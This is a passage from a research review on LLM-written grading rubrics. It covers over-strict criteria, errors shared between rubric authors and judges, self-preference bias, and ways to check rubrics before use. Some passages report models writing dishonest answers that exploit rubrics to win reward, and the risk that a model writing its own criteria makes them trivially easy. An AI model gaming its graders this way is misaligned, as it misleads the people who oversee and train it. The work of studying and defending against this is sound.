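| One paragraph, with an overall verdict | 97.9% | 4.2% |
| Each criterion scored 1–5, with at least 4 needed on all | 95.8% | 8.3% |

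Both rubrics caught every flawed report in all three formats. Using Haiku or Opus as the judge made just as little difference. With Opus's criteria, all three judges agreed almost perfectly on rejecting good work, so agreement among judges is not evidence that a rubric is right.

Length alone did not make the rubrics strict. Going from two hand-written criteria to six raised the share of flawed reports caught from 52.1% to 100%, while the share of correct reports passed stayed at 95.8%. With only Opus's four most important criteria, just 20.8% of correct reports passed.

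The all-must-pass rule makes unnecessary demands especially harmful because the criteria's pass rates multiply. If ten criteria each have a 95% pass rate, only about 60% of reports pass them all. Asgari and colleagues tested this calculation on 12 versions of the rubrics and found that it predicted the actual pass rates within 2 points. A single criterion that nearly every correct report fails brings the overall pass rate close to zero.

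The choice of judge mattered much more when the rubric left the judge to set the standard. Asgari and colleagues had the judges rate reports from 1 to 5 on general qualities such as completeness, and passed only those with top marks. Haiku then passed 12.5% of the correct reports, Sonnet 56.2% and Opus 79.2%. With no rubric, the judges passed every correct report but also most of those that missed a problem. Sonnet passed all of these, Haiku 83.3% and Opus 75.0%. So the judges needed a rubric, but Opus's criteria replaced their leniency with another serious error.

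Qin and colleagues also tested the effect of changing the judge while keeping the same 60 rubrics and the answers written to exploit them. The verdict on whether the attack had succeeded never changed. However, only 10 of the 60 answers were dishonest, so a different judge had few chances to change the result. All the judges in both studies were also Claude models.

Judge errors can also be large. Siro and colleagues had several older models apply a rubric that Llama-3.3-70B had written. The intraclass correlation between the judges was 0.73–0.81 on dialogue, but on summaries of biomedical papers it was below 0.2 for every criterion, including "accuracy" and "completeness", which the judges had to interpret with their own knowledge. Disagreement like this suggests that the criteria are too vague or the task is too hard for the judges, but agreement is weaker evidence that the grades are right.

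### The effect on human-labelled data

The security reports were artificial, so Asgari and colleagues repeated the test on two datasets that people had labelled. SummEdits contains summaries of conversations, some with factual errors. RAGTruth contains answers and news summaries, some with claims that their sources don't support. Opus wrote ten general criteria for each dataset in order of importance, and Sonnet applied the first three, the first six or all ten:

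| Grading method | SummEdits: correct passed | SummEdits: flawed caught | RAGTruth: correct passed | RAGTruth: flawed caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checklist | 91.1% | 76.0% | 80.6% | 88.1% |
| Three criteria | 86.3% | 77.4% | 77.5% | 92.5% |
| Six criteria | 79.5% | 80.8% | 55.6% | 96.2% |
| Ten criteria | 76.7% | 83.6% | 41.2% | 95.0% |

On SummEdits, the extra criteria failed somewhat more correct summaries than flawed ones. On RAGTruth, three criteria did about as well overall as no checklist, but ten did much worse. The last four caught no additional flawed responses and failed another 14% of the correct ones.

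One RAGTruth question asks why Oracle has two chief executives. According to the sources, the founder stepped down and two people took over the role. One response gave this as the reason, and the human annotators accepted it. It failed Opus's rubric under a criterion against drawing conclusions that go beyond the sources. That criterion alone failed more than half of the 40 faithful answers, because answering a question from several passages usually requires some inference.

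These results are milder than the security ones and only indirectly relevant to instance-specific rubrics, since each list of criteria covered a whole dataset. Part of the loss on RAGTruth came from requiring every criterion to pass, since Sonnet did much better when it read the same ten criteria as one paragraph.

### How a test set can hide a bad rubric

Developers often test a judge by planting errors in good responses, so most of the test set is flawed. A rubric that rejects nearly everything then looks accurate. Asgari and colleagues illustrate this with a larger set of security reports and a shorter rubric that Opus had written. The last two columns follow from the two rates:

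| Rubric | Correct passed | Flawed caught | Accuracy if 90% are flawed | Accuracy if 50% are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 97.2% | 83.3% | 85% | 90% |
| Written by Opus | 5.6% | 98.6% | 89% | 52% |
| Reject everything | 0% | 100% | 90% | 50% |

On the mostly flawed set, rejecting every report without reading it gets the best score. Opus's rubric, though useless for recognising good work, also beats the hand-written one. Reporting the two rates separately makes the fault obvious. Asgari and colleagues also cite earlier work in which small edits to a rubric changed a judge's verdicts but still passed ordinary validation.

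### Would another author make the same mistakes?

Using several rubric authors reduces the error substantially only if their mistakes differ. Most of the evidence on this comes from multiple-choice tests, where researchers can easily check whether two models gave the same wrong answer.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models on the smaller leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. On the larger one, where questions usually had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Errors in the answer keys may explain some of this, because two good models that agree on the right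 answer count as sharing a mistake when the key is wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found a similar trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers, and the more capable models had higher κₚ, a measure like Cohen's kappa in which the agreement expected by chance depends on the two models' accuracy. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would choose the same option about 65% of the time. If they actually do so 80% of the time, κₚ is 1 − 0.20/0.35, or about 0.4. (The full version uses the probabilities that the models give to each option.)

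These results apply most directly to answer-key criteria. An author that writes an answer key without a reference has to answer the question itself, so two authors with the same false belief will probably both include it in their rubrics. Multiple-choice tests are much weaker evidence of whether two authors would both demand unnecessary advice in a security report.

Qin and colleagues provide more direct evidence, because they had different models write rubrics for the same unanswerable questions. Rubrics by GPT-5.6 Sol rewarded a dishonest answer on 15 of 150 tasks, and rubrics by DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so on 25. Both sets of rubrics failed on 13 of the same tasks, but we would expect only two or three shared tasks if the failures were unrelated. The correlation is 0.63, close to the 0.6 in the illustration.

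Opus 5's rubrics failed on 16 of the 45 hard tasks. Sonnet 5's and DeepSeek's rubrics also failed on all 16, so using either model's rubrics instead would not have prevented any of these failures.

Much of this overlap probably comes from differences in how hard the tasks are. Among the hard tasks alone, DeepSeek's and GPT-5.5's rubrics both failed on 24, only slightly more than the 21 expected by chance. The cause hardly matters to a developer, since a second author offers little protection on a task where both authors' rubrics fail. A more serious problem is that the same attacker and final check evaluated every rubric. A mistake in that check could make acceptable rubrics from several authors look like failures.

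Some failures are random. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each of 45 hard tasks, and on 27 of those tasks some rubrics succeeded and others failed. Combining several rubrics from the same author might remove this random error, but it can't remove a mistake the author makes every time. That may be why GPT-4o-mini gained nothing on *RubricBench* from sampling 32 rubrics instead of four.

### A weakness that three authors share

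*Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price et al., 2026) looked for shared weaknesses on ordinary health questions. Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Opus 5 wrote rubrics for 105 HealthBench prompts without seeing the physicians' criteria. GPT-5.6 Terra answered the prompts, then made the smallest edits needed for each answer to meet every generated criterion. Gemini 3.8 Flash checked whether the edited answers met more of the physicians' criteria.

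Improvement here is the net number of physician criteria gained, as a share of those the original answers failed. If the original answers failed ten and the edited ones failed eight, the improvement is 0.2. Editing answers to meet all of Qwen's criteria produced no improvement, and meeting all of Opus's produced a small one. But editing answers to fail the generated criteria made them fail many of the physicians' criteria too. All three authors' rubrics showed this asymmetry, so they were much more useful for detecting a worse answer than for showing how to improve a good one.

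One explanation is that all three rubric authors listed the basics, which a strong model's answer already covers, and left out what the physicians still found missing. But meeting all the physicians' criteria did not reliably raise scores on the generated rubrics either, so the generated criteria may describe other reasonable improvements that the physicians didn't ask for. Skalnes and colleagues didn't combine the three rubrics, so we don't know whether a combined rubric would have covered more of the physicians' criteria.

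The result seems to conflict with the HealthBench gains that Gunjal and colleagues achieved by training on generated rubrics. But they trained Qwen2.5-7B, a much weaker policy with more of the basics to learn, and their best generated rubrics came from an author that was given reference answers. Generated rubrics may become less useful for training as policies improve.

Rubric authors differ in what they emphasise. In the study by Siro and colleagues, GPT-4o and Llama both included coherence, relevance and engagement in their criteria for dialogue, but GPT-4o added depth, creativity, humour and politeness, while Llama added fluency and understanding of context. These differences should make their errors less similar, although both models are now old and their criteria were much more general than instance-specific ones.

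### How much do extra authors add?

Nobody has measured the correlation between authors' errors across a wide range of tasks, but studies of judge panels suggest what it might be. *SynthAVE* (2026), which tests automatic labelling of products in online shops, converts a panel of n judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The average correlation between the judges' errors, ρ, was 0.53 for judges from the same family and 0.34 for judges from different families. Overall, 21 judges were worth about 2.6 independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) also estimates that a panel of any size is worth at most about 2.6 votes. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), 32 judges were worth only 2.0 to 2.2 votes on right-or-wrong errors in three language-inference tasks.

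If rubric authors' errors were as closely related as those of the *SynthAVE* judges, three authors from one family would reduce the standard deviation in the illustration from 0.112 to 0.088, and three from different families would reduce it to 0.080. That is a worthwhile improvement, but well short of the 0.065 for three independent authors.

A weaker rubric author that makes different mistakes may be a better addition than the second-strongest one. In the 32-judge study, replacing some of the most accurate judges with weaker ones that made different mistakes improved both the panel's accuracy and its number of effective votes. These studies tested only judges, not rubric authors.

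### When the author and the graded model are related

If the rubric author and the graded model come from the same family, a shared error can also favour that family. Suppose a family's models usually end security reports with advice on how to fix the problems. A rubric author from that family may require such advice, and other models in the family will meet the requirement without being any better at finding problems. Asgari and colleagues warn that a policy trained on rubrics from its own family learns to agree with that family. This is a plausible inference from their results, but they used only Claude models as rubric authors and didn't compare how different families scored.

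Related models can also make the same mistakes. Goel and colleagues had judges mark free-text answers without a reference solution, which is much like writing an answer key without one. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially related ones, because they accepted wrong answers that they would also have given. A model that puts its own wrong answer in a rubric would give its relatives the same advantage, even if an unrelated judge applied the rubric.

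Most research on family bias is about the judge. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found that judges can favour their own responses even when a program can verify every criterion. On HealthBench, where physicians wrote the rubrics, the bias shifted some models' scores by up to 10 points. The bias varied a lot between models. GPT-5 wrongly credited its own responses 1.54 times as often as those of unrelated models, while for Llama 4 Maverick the ratio was 0.71.

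A general rubric doesn't seem to remove judges' bias toward their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges given five criteria ranked their own medical answers 1.22 places higher than other judges did, compared with 1.26 places when they had no criteria. Lin found no such preference when two model families graded each other's exam answers. The official answers may have prevented it, but the test was limited because it included only one model per family.

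Choosing a judge from an unrelated model family helps only with the judge's own bias. The rubric author's preferences stay in the rubric, and every judge applies them. But the rubric author normally writes the rubric before seeing the responses to be graded, so it can't recognise and reward responses from its own model family, as a judge might.

One result from Qin and colleagues suggests that it doesn't always matter whether a rubric's author and the model being graded come from the same family. Opus 5's rubrics failed on 16 of the 45 hard tasks when Opus 5 wrote the dishonest answers, and on 15 when GPT-5.5 did. But both models could read the rubric, so neither had to guess what an Opus model would reward. A better test would have models from several families write rubrics for the same prompts, then have a single judge from outside those families use every rubric to grade responses from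 all of them. If each family scored higher under its own rubrics than human graders thought it deserved, the bias would have to come from the rubric authors.

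## How can written criteria be checked before they are used?

Two authors often make the same mistakes, so a second rubric is a weak check on the first. Developers can also test the criteria directly before grading starts. The easiest test is to have a model reread the rubric. Stronger tests use outside evidence, such as sample responses, known preferences, labelled outputs or expert opinion. These take more work, and each still misses certain errors.

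### Review by a model without labels

Developers often ask a model to review a rubric for gaps and unclear wording, sometimes several times in a row. Asgari and colleagues tested this on their 12 simulated cloud systems with two starting rubrics, the hand-written one and the label-taught one. Opus had drafted the label-taught rubric and revised it once after seeing 36 reports marked pass or fail.

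A model then revised each rubric four times without labels. It was told to look for ambiguity, gaps, criteria that another judge might misread and flaws that no criterion would catch. Sonnet graded 108 reports with the revised rubrics. Twelve reports left out a real weakness that the rubric's author had not anticipated.

| How the model revised the rubric | Hand-written rubric: correct reports passed | Label-taught rubric: unanticipated omissions caught |
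|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 97.2% | 100% |
| Opus, no restrictions (two runs) | 5.6% and 11.1% | 25.0% and 8.3% |
| Sonnet, no restrictions | 63.9% | 25.0% |
| Haiku, no restrictions | 5.6% | 66.7% |
| Opus, same number of criteria | 72.2% | 16.7% |
| Opus, only deleting or merging | 100% | 100% |

The hand-written rubric became far too strict, growing from one requirement for advice on fixing a problem to 13 in Opus's final version. The label-taught rubric went wrong at a broad criterion that required the report to mention every other real weakness. Opus deleted this criterion as too vague, Sonnet replaced it with a fixed list, and Haiku sometimes wrote the expected answer into it.

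Across all revisions, the models deleted 186 criteria. Of these, 78 had each caught a flawed report that no other criterion caught, and only two had helped to fail a correct report. The starting rubrics contained few criteria that failed correct reports, so there were few of that kind to delete. Some of the 78 catches probably survived in merged criteria, since the count includes the revisions limited to deleting and merging, which lost nothing.

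Letting the model write its own test cases didn't help either. Asgari and colleagues tried this on Opus's original draft, which passed only 5.6% of correct reports. The model wrote test reports and the verdicts they should receive, then revised the rubric whenever a judge disagreed. The judge agreed on at least 71 of the 72 test reports in every round, yet after three rounds the rubric still passed only 5.6% of the real correct reports. The model's "correct" test reports included advice on fixing problems, so they met the requirement that was making the rubric reject real correct reports.

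The human-labelled datasets gave similar results. On RAGTruth, a label-taught rubric passed 71.4% of faithful responses before self-review and 48.2% after two rounds. When self-review could only delete or merge criteria, the rubric passed 69.6%. On SummEdits, deleting and merging lowered the share of correct summaries passed from 78.4% to 70.6%, partly because the merged criteria were longer. The drop was only four summaries and could be chance. Deleting and merging still look like the safest changes to allow without labels, but they can't add a missing criterion.

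### Statistical filters

Other methods look at how responses score on each criterion. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, describe one called Recursive Rubric Decomposition:

1. A model reads the prompt and eight sample responses, four each from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and proposes criteria.
2. If more than two of the responses meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones.
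3. A filter removes any criterion that favours the output of the much weaker Llama 3 8B over GPT-4o's, on the assumption that it rewards the wrong thing.
4. A model removes criteria that largely repeat others.
5. The process stops after 15 rejected proposals, by which time the average rubric has grown from about seven criteria to 20.

Some of the remaining criteria still overlap, and equal weights would count the same quality twice. Shen and colleagues therefore set the weights in proportion to

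w ∝ Σ^(−1/2) · **1**

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the criteria scores, which can be estimated from unlabelled responses, and **1** is a column of ones. If two of three criteria with equal variance correlate at 0.8 and the third is unrelated to both, the weights are in the ratio 0.75 : 0.75 : 1. The overlapping pair then counts about 1.5 times as much as the third criterion, instead of twice as much under equal weights. Two almost identical criteria would together still count about 1.4 times as much as the third, so the formula reduces double counting but doesn't remove it.

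The table shows accuracy on difficult pairs from JudgeBench. The same model writes the criteria and applies them.

| Rubric | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 57.4% |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9% | 41.5% |
| Written from the prompt and sample responses | 66.8% | 56.0% |
| Full method, equal weights | 70.0% | 61.1% |
| Full method, weights adjusted for overlap | 73.3% | 64.8% |

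Rubrics written from the prompt alone did worse than guessing. For GPT-4o, showing the rubric writer sample responses accounted for 23.9 of the 30.4 points gained over those rubrics. Splitting, filtering and weighting together added the other 6.5 points. Shen and colleagues did not test filtering separately, so its contribution is unknown.

The method did less well in a comparison by Yang and colleagues, who used DeepSeek-V4-Flash to write the criteria and GPT-4.1-mini to apply them. With equal weights, it averaged 71.6% over nine test sets, against 71.1% for criteria written directly from the prompt. On safety pairs it scored 76.4%, almost 10 points below the directly written criteria.

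The filter that compares GPT-4o with Llama may be part of the reason. Shen and colleagues warn that it can fail where people prefer caution, brevity, honest uncertainty or a refusal, and they recommend switching it off in those cases. A stronger model can also do worse on a particular detail. If GPT-4o recommended the wrong dose of bicarbonate and Llama got it right, the filter would remove the correct criterion.

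Asgari and colleagues suggest a simpler check that also needs no labels. Developers can look for criteria that nearly every output fails, because these usually demand something the task doesn't require. This advice seems to conflict with the splitting step, which favours criteria that few responses meet, but the right choice depends on the scoring rule. A criterion that only two of eight good responses meet can help to rank them, but if a response must pass every criterion, the other six fail.

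### Tests against known preferences and reference answers

A preference label provides outside evidence for checking a rubric on a particular prompt. *OpenRubrics* and *CDRRM* both keep a rubric only if a model using it picks the preferred response. If there are more than two responses, *OpenRubrics* compares all pairs and requires the model to agree with the labels on at least half.

This test is easy to pass. With one pair, a useless rubric will pass half the time if the judge guesses. Four responses make six pairs, and a judge that guesses independently on each will get at least three right 66% of the time. A useless rubric can also pass because a good judge may choose correctly without its help. The rubric's author has also already seen the pair and its label, so passing is weak evidence that the criteria will work on new responses.

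Both filters keep or discard the whole rubric, so an unnecessary criterion stays in if the final choice is right. This fits the finding in *CDRRM* that deleting a few criteria from the *OpenRubrics* data barely changed accuracy. Neither project tested its system without the filter, so it is unclear how much the filters help.

Testing each criterion separately is more informative. Xu, Potje and colleagues (2026), in *SibylSense*, do this by comparing an expert-approved reference answer with several candidate answers:

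criterion score = (verdict on the reference) − (average verdict on the candidates)

They also subtract a penalty if repeated verdicts vary. The table applies the basic formula to the bicarbonate question with four invented candidates:

| Criterion | Reference meets it | Candidates that meet it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | yes | 1 of 4 | 0.75 |
| Uses clear language | yes | 4 of 4 | 0 |
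| Recommends consulting a kidney specialist | no | 2 of 4 | −0.5 |

The last row shows how a reference can reveal an unnecessary requirement, since an expert-approved answer doesn't meet it. The system stores criteria that score well and shows them to the author as examples for later prompts, where no reference is available.

A criterion can score well on this test just because it describes an incidental feature of the reference, such as its length or layout. And if every candidate gets the dose right, the dose criterion scores zero no matter how important it is. Xu and colleagues look for missing criteria by training a policy on the current rubrics and drawing new candidates from it. These candidates meet the existing criteria, so if they still fall short of the reference, that suggests the criteria are missing something.

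### Assigning credit and blame on labelled outputs

Labelled outputs can show which criteria catch flawed work and which fail good work. Asgari and colleagues use one pass-or-fail label per report, with no explanation. A report must meet every criterion to pass, and they divide responsibility for each failed report equally among the criteria it didn't meet.

The equal split follows from the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. Here the players are the criteria. Let F be the set of criteria that a report fails, and |F| its size. If we add the criteria one at a time, in random order, to an empty rubric, which every report passes, the verdict changes to fail when we add the first member of F, and later additions don't change it.

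A criterion's Shapley value is the chance that it causes this change. Each member of F is equally likely to arrive first, so

share of criterion j = 1/|F| if the report fails criterion j, and 0 otherwise

The shares for each failed report add up to 1. A share counts as credit if the report is flawed and as blame if it is correct. A criterion has a unique catch if it is the only one that a flawed report fails. Developers can calculate all this without regrading, because the judge has already answered every criterion.

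Consider three criteria for the report on public payroll files:

- A: identifies the public payroll folder
- B: points out that nothing records who reads the files
- C: recommends a way to fix the problem

A judge applies them to four invented reports:

| Report | Label | Criteria it fails | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | flawed | B | B: 1 credit (unique catch) |
| 2 | flawed | A, B, C | A, B and C: 1/3 credit each |
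| 3 | correct | C | C: 1 blame |
| 4 | correct | none | none |

A has 1/3 credit, B has 4/3, and C has 1/3 credit and 1 blame. The credits add up to the two flawed reports caught, and the blame adds up to the one correct report failed. C should be deleted, because the correct Report 3 would then pass and both flawed reports would still be caught. B should stay, because the flawed Report 1 would pass without it.

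Deleting A would also change no verdicts, although A covers the most serious problem in the system. None of the four reports misses only the payroll folder, so A is never the only criterion to catch a bad report. A criterion may therefore get low credit because the labelled reports didn't test it, not because it is useless. Each criterion's share also depends on the other criteria, so developers have to recalculate the shares whenever they change the criteria.

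On the real rubrics, the calculation clearly separated good criteria from bad ones. The 92 criteria in Opus's original draft together received the blame for failing 34 of the 36 correct reports. When Opus revised the draft using labels, it added 23 criteria that together received credit for 25.5 reports and no blame.

The equal split applies only to rubrics in which every criterion must pass. A weighted sum already shows each criterion's contribution to the score, which is its weight times its verdict.

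### Deciding which revisions to accept

Asgari and colleagues then used credit and blame to decide which of a model's proposed revisions to accept. They call such a rule a gate and compared four:

| Gate | What it blocks | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Regression test | The whole revision, if results get worse on labelled reports from four systems | Accepted a revision that cut correct reports passed on the other eight systems from 95.8% to 70.8% |
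| Freeze | Changes to criteria that came from people or labels, and new criteria that fail more than half of all reports | Let in harmful criteria that failed fewer reports than that |
| Credit and blame | Deleting a criterion with a unique catch, adding one with any blame, and rewrites that do either kind of damage | Allowed deletion of the broad criterion about other weaknesses |
| Credit and blame plus freeze | Everything that either gate blocks | Let in one harmful rewrite as if it were a new criterion |

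The third gate failed for the same reason that A looked useless in the example. Each system had only one report with an unanticipated omission, and Asgari and colleagues set aside each report's label while scoring it. When they scored the report with the omission, the gate therefore had no evidence that the broad criterion was needed. The freeze protected this criterion because the criterion came from the label round.

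The combined gate kept nine of the ten revision series within 5 points of their starting quality on the eight evaluation systems. The exception was Sonnet's revision of the label-taught rubric, which passed 58.3% of correct reports, down from 75.0%. Sonnet had rewritten the broad criterion so heavily that the software treated it as new, so the freeze did not apply. The results were similar when Haiku or Opus replaced Sonnet as the judge.

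However, a gate that rejected every revision would also have scored ten out of ten on this test. The combined gate prevents damage, but there is little evidence that it lets improvements through. In one series of revisions that Asgari and colleagues examined in detail, the hand-written rubric caught none of the unanticipated omissions, either before revision or after gating.

On RAGTruth, freezing criteria prevented an improvement in one series of revisions. The gate based only on credit and blame raised the pass rate for faithful responses from 71.4% to 85.7% and caught slightly more flawed responses. The combined gate changed neither figure because it had frozen all ten criteria.

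On SummEdits, the gate recovered only about half of the loss. The share of correct summaries that passed fell from 78.4% to 58.8% without the gate and to 68.6% with it. Some of what was learned from the labels was in individual clauses, but the freeze applied to whole criteria.

### Lists of faults and human audits

Gates need labelled outputs, but reviewers can also inspect the rubric directly. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, list nine ways a rubric can be faulty, a taxonomy they call RIFT:

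- subjective language
- criteria that give the judge nothing definite to check against
- several requirements in one criterion
- missing criteria
- criteria that don't fit the task
- overly rigid criteria
- redundant criteria
- criteria that a response can satisfy without being good
- weights that don't reflect importance

They also calculate 17 measures of rubric quality. One is the content validity ratio, which comes from educational testing. A panel of N experts votes on whether a criterion is essential, and if n of them say yes,

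ratio = (n − N/2) / (N/2)

With five experts, four votes in favour give a ratio of 0.6, and one vote gives −0.6. In this study, GPT-5.5 filled the role of all five experts.

To test the measures, Aich and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 introduce known faults into 60 rubrics written by human experts, producing 720 damaged versions. On the 480 versions with half of the criteria affected, a simple classifier used the changes in the 17 measures to identify which of eight faults was present, and was right 75.0% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8, which read the rubrics directly, was right 56.7% of the time and recognised only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound.

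The comparison gives the classifier an advantage, because it had each rubric's original as a baseline and never had to recognise a sound rubric. Developers checking a new rubric have no undamaged version to compare it with. Still, Opus found fault with most of the good rubrics, which is a reason not to rely on a model's impression of a rubric.

Bad changes can also raise a rubric's scores. Merging criteria raised a rubric's relevance score, even though combining several requirements into one criterion is a listed fault. A developer who optimised this score would favour the kind of merging that produced longer criteria on SummEdits.

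Aich and colleagues also report that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics gave more weight to less essential criteria. But GPT-5.5's simulated panel decided which criteria were essential, so the panel may have been wrong rather than the experts. Their measure of how much a response can score while failing an essential criterion is easier to verify. In the four-criterion bicarbonate example, a response that gets the dose wrong but meets every other criterion still earns 67% of the points. Developers can calculate this for any criterion they consider essential.

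Human audits avoid relying on a simulated panel, but they are slow. If checking each criterion took one minute, checking all of the about 150,000 criteria in Gunjal and colleagues' medical data would take 2,500 hours, and checking a random sample of 200 would take a little over three. If 10% of the sample were faulty, the true rate would probably be between 6% and 14%, but most of the faulty criteria would remain in the data.

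Auditors may also miss harmful criteria that look sensible. Furuhashi and colleagues judged most of their least helpful checklist items to be reasonable. Experts can disagree about sound criteria too, as they did in *PRBench*. Audits are probably most useful for criteria that a reviewer can check against a definite source, such as a dose.

### How many labels are enough?

A few dozen labels can correct a widespread mistake in a rubric. Opus repaired its draft using 36 labelled reports from four of the 12 systems, and the revised rubric passed 75.0% of correct reports from the other eight. Among RAGTruth responses that Opus had not seen, using 48 labels raised the share of faithful responses that passed from 42.9% to 71.4%. Xu and colleagues usually use eight expert-approved answers, and report that their stored criteria often stabilise with fewer than ten.

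To check criteria for rare flaws, Asgari and colleagues recommend at least two labelled examples of each flaw per system. If a flaw occurs in 10% of outputs, developers need a random sample of 46 outputs to have a 95% chance of finding at least two examples. If it occurs in 2%, they need 236. Planting flaws takes less work but only covers flaws that someone has thought of.

Small samples can also fail to reveal a criterion that is slightly too strict. Each system had only three correct reports, so a criterion that wrongly fails 5% of correct reports has just a 14% chance of failing at least one of them. A check that blocks any criterion that fails a correct report would therefore usually let it through. These small errors add up across criteria because a report must pass every one.

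Instance-specific rubrics make the problem worse. The gate that kept nine of ten series close to their starting quality used eight labelled reports from the same system for each decision. Labelling eight outputs for each of the 2,560 prompts in *MatrixReward* would take about 20,000 labels. Developers can more realistically label outputs for a sample of prompts, correct the rubric author's general habits, and accept that mistakes specific to one prompt will remain.

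### Can a weak overseer vet a criterion it couldn't have written?

A weak overseer seems to do better when it can see how a criterion changes responses. Yang and colleagues also tested whether Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite could spot a harmful criterion added to a good rubric. It was less accurate than DeepSeek, choosing correctly on only 15% of HealthBench rubrics when it compared the text of the two versions, which suggests that it tended to prefer the one with the extra criterion. When it compared responses written to satisfy each version, it was right 76% of the time. Its accuracy also rose from 36% to 77% on *RubricBench* and from 34% to 65% on ResearchQA, a set of research questions.

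On all three datasets, Flash-Lite did better using responses than DeepSeek-V4-Flash did using the text of the rubrics. So a model can reject some bad criteria without being able to recognise them from their text, but only if it can tell which response is better. Yang and colleagues warn that a model may misjudge responses it can't verify, such as complex code, and suggest running the code instead. Their results fit this warning, as their rubrics raised accuracy from 62.1% to 89.6% on JudgeBench's reasoning pairs but only from 67.1% to 68.5% on its coding pairs.

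An overseer with no medical training could probably see that mentioning "immulcifiers" doesn't improve an answer about boric acid, but it couldn't tell whether a patient should receive 150 or 300 mEq of bicarbonate by comparing two well-written responses. To check the dose, it needs a trustworthy source or pass/fail labels from someone who knows the right one. With enough labels, it can reject a criterion that fails good answers, even if it doesn't understand why the criterion is wrong.

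## Does it matter which of the author, the judge and the graded model is strongest?

In most of the pipelines described so far, the rubric author is more capable than the graded model. A frontier developer can't arrange this for its best model, because no stronger model exists to write the rubrics. Results from the usual arrangement may therefore not apply to the models that are hardest to oversee.

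There are 13 ways to rank three roles by ability if ties count, and researchers have tried only a few. At one extreme, *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks via Rubric-based Self-play on Pre-training Text* (2026) has a single 7B model write the rubrics, answer the questions and grade the answers. The table places the main studies by the rough general ability of their models:

| Ordering | Author | Judge | Graded model | Study |
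|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author > judge > graded model | GPT-4o or o3-mini | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | Gunjal and colleagues |
| Author > graded model > judge | o3-mini | Qwen3-1.7B with probe | Qwen3-4B | Xie and colleagues |
| Judge > author = graded model | Qwen-7B | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | Gunjal and colleagues, author comparison |
| All equal | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks via Rubric-based Self-play on Pre-training Text* |
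| Author = graded model > judge | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | *EvoLM* |
| Graded model > author = judge | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 5 | Qin and colleagues |

The last row is the one that matters for overseeing frontier systems, and it is the only one without a training run.

### When the author is strongest

The first row resembles teaching by a stronger model, because the policy learns to meet the author's criteria. This can work better than copying good answers. In the HealthBench experiments by Gunjal and colleagues, a policy trained to imitate clinician-approved answers scored 20.4%, while one trained on rubrics that o3-mini wrote from such answers scored 35.9%. But the policy can only learn to meet criteria that the author was able to write down.

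A stronger author is not always necessary. A policy trained with rubrics from Qwen-7B was almost as good as policies trained with rubrics from much larger models. In *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), an 8B author saw the responses before writing criteria, and its rubrics produced a better policy than fixed rubrics that Qwen3-235B wrote from the prompt alone. Seeing the responses seems to have mattered more than the author's size.

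In the self-play study, replacing the 7B model with a stronger teacher for writing rubrics and grading did not significantly improve results on HealthBench. The paper suggests that its training method hid the benefit, because the method learns only from the best and worst responses to each question. Self-grading also introduces the judge's bias towards its own responses. Pombal and colleagues found this bias to be relatively low on criteria about following instructions and higher on criteria that describe a fault.

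### When the graded model helps to write its own test

If a model earns reward for meeting its own criteria, it has a reason to write easy ones. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) warns that such a model could produce a few trivial criteria and collect full marks. *EvoLM* avoids this by rewarding the author for something else. One Qwen3-8B model writes both rubrics and responses, using different prompts, and a frozen Qwen3-1.7B judge does all the scoring. Training alternates between two phases:

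1. For 50 steps, the model learns to answer, with the judge's rubric scores on eight responses per question as rewards.
2. For the next 50 steps, the model learns to write rubrics. It proposes several rubrics for a question, and the judge uses each to score a current response and one from 20 to 100 steps earlier.

The method assumes that the later response is better, so a rubric earns more if it widens the gap between the two scores:

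reward = 0.7 × (J(q, r, a⁺) − J(q, r, a⁻)) + 0.3 × F(r)

J is the judge's score from 0 to 1, q is the question, r is the rubric, a⁺ is the later response and a⁻ is the earlier one. F(r) is 1 if the rubric has the right format and 0 otherwise. If the judge gives the later response 0.8 and the earlier one 0.5, a rubric in the right format gets 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.51. A trivial rubric that both responses satisfy gets only the 0.3 for format.

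The alternation also keeps the rubrics from becoming too easy. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026), when all the responses to a prompt got the same score, it was almost always because they all met every criterion.

The table compares *EvoLM*'s rubrics with rubrics from models that had no such training, all applied by the 1.7B judge. The last row uses a conventional reward model instead of a rubric.

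| Source of the scores | RewardBench 2 | JudgeBench | Average of the trained policy on 12 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
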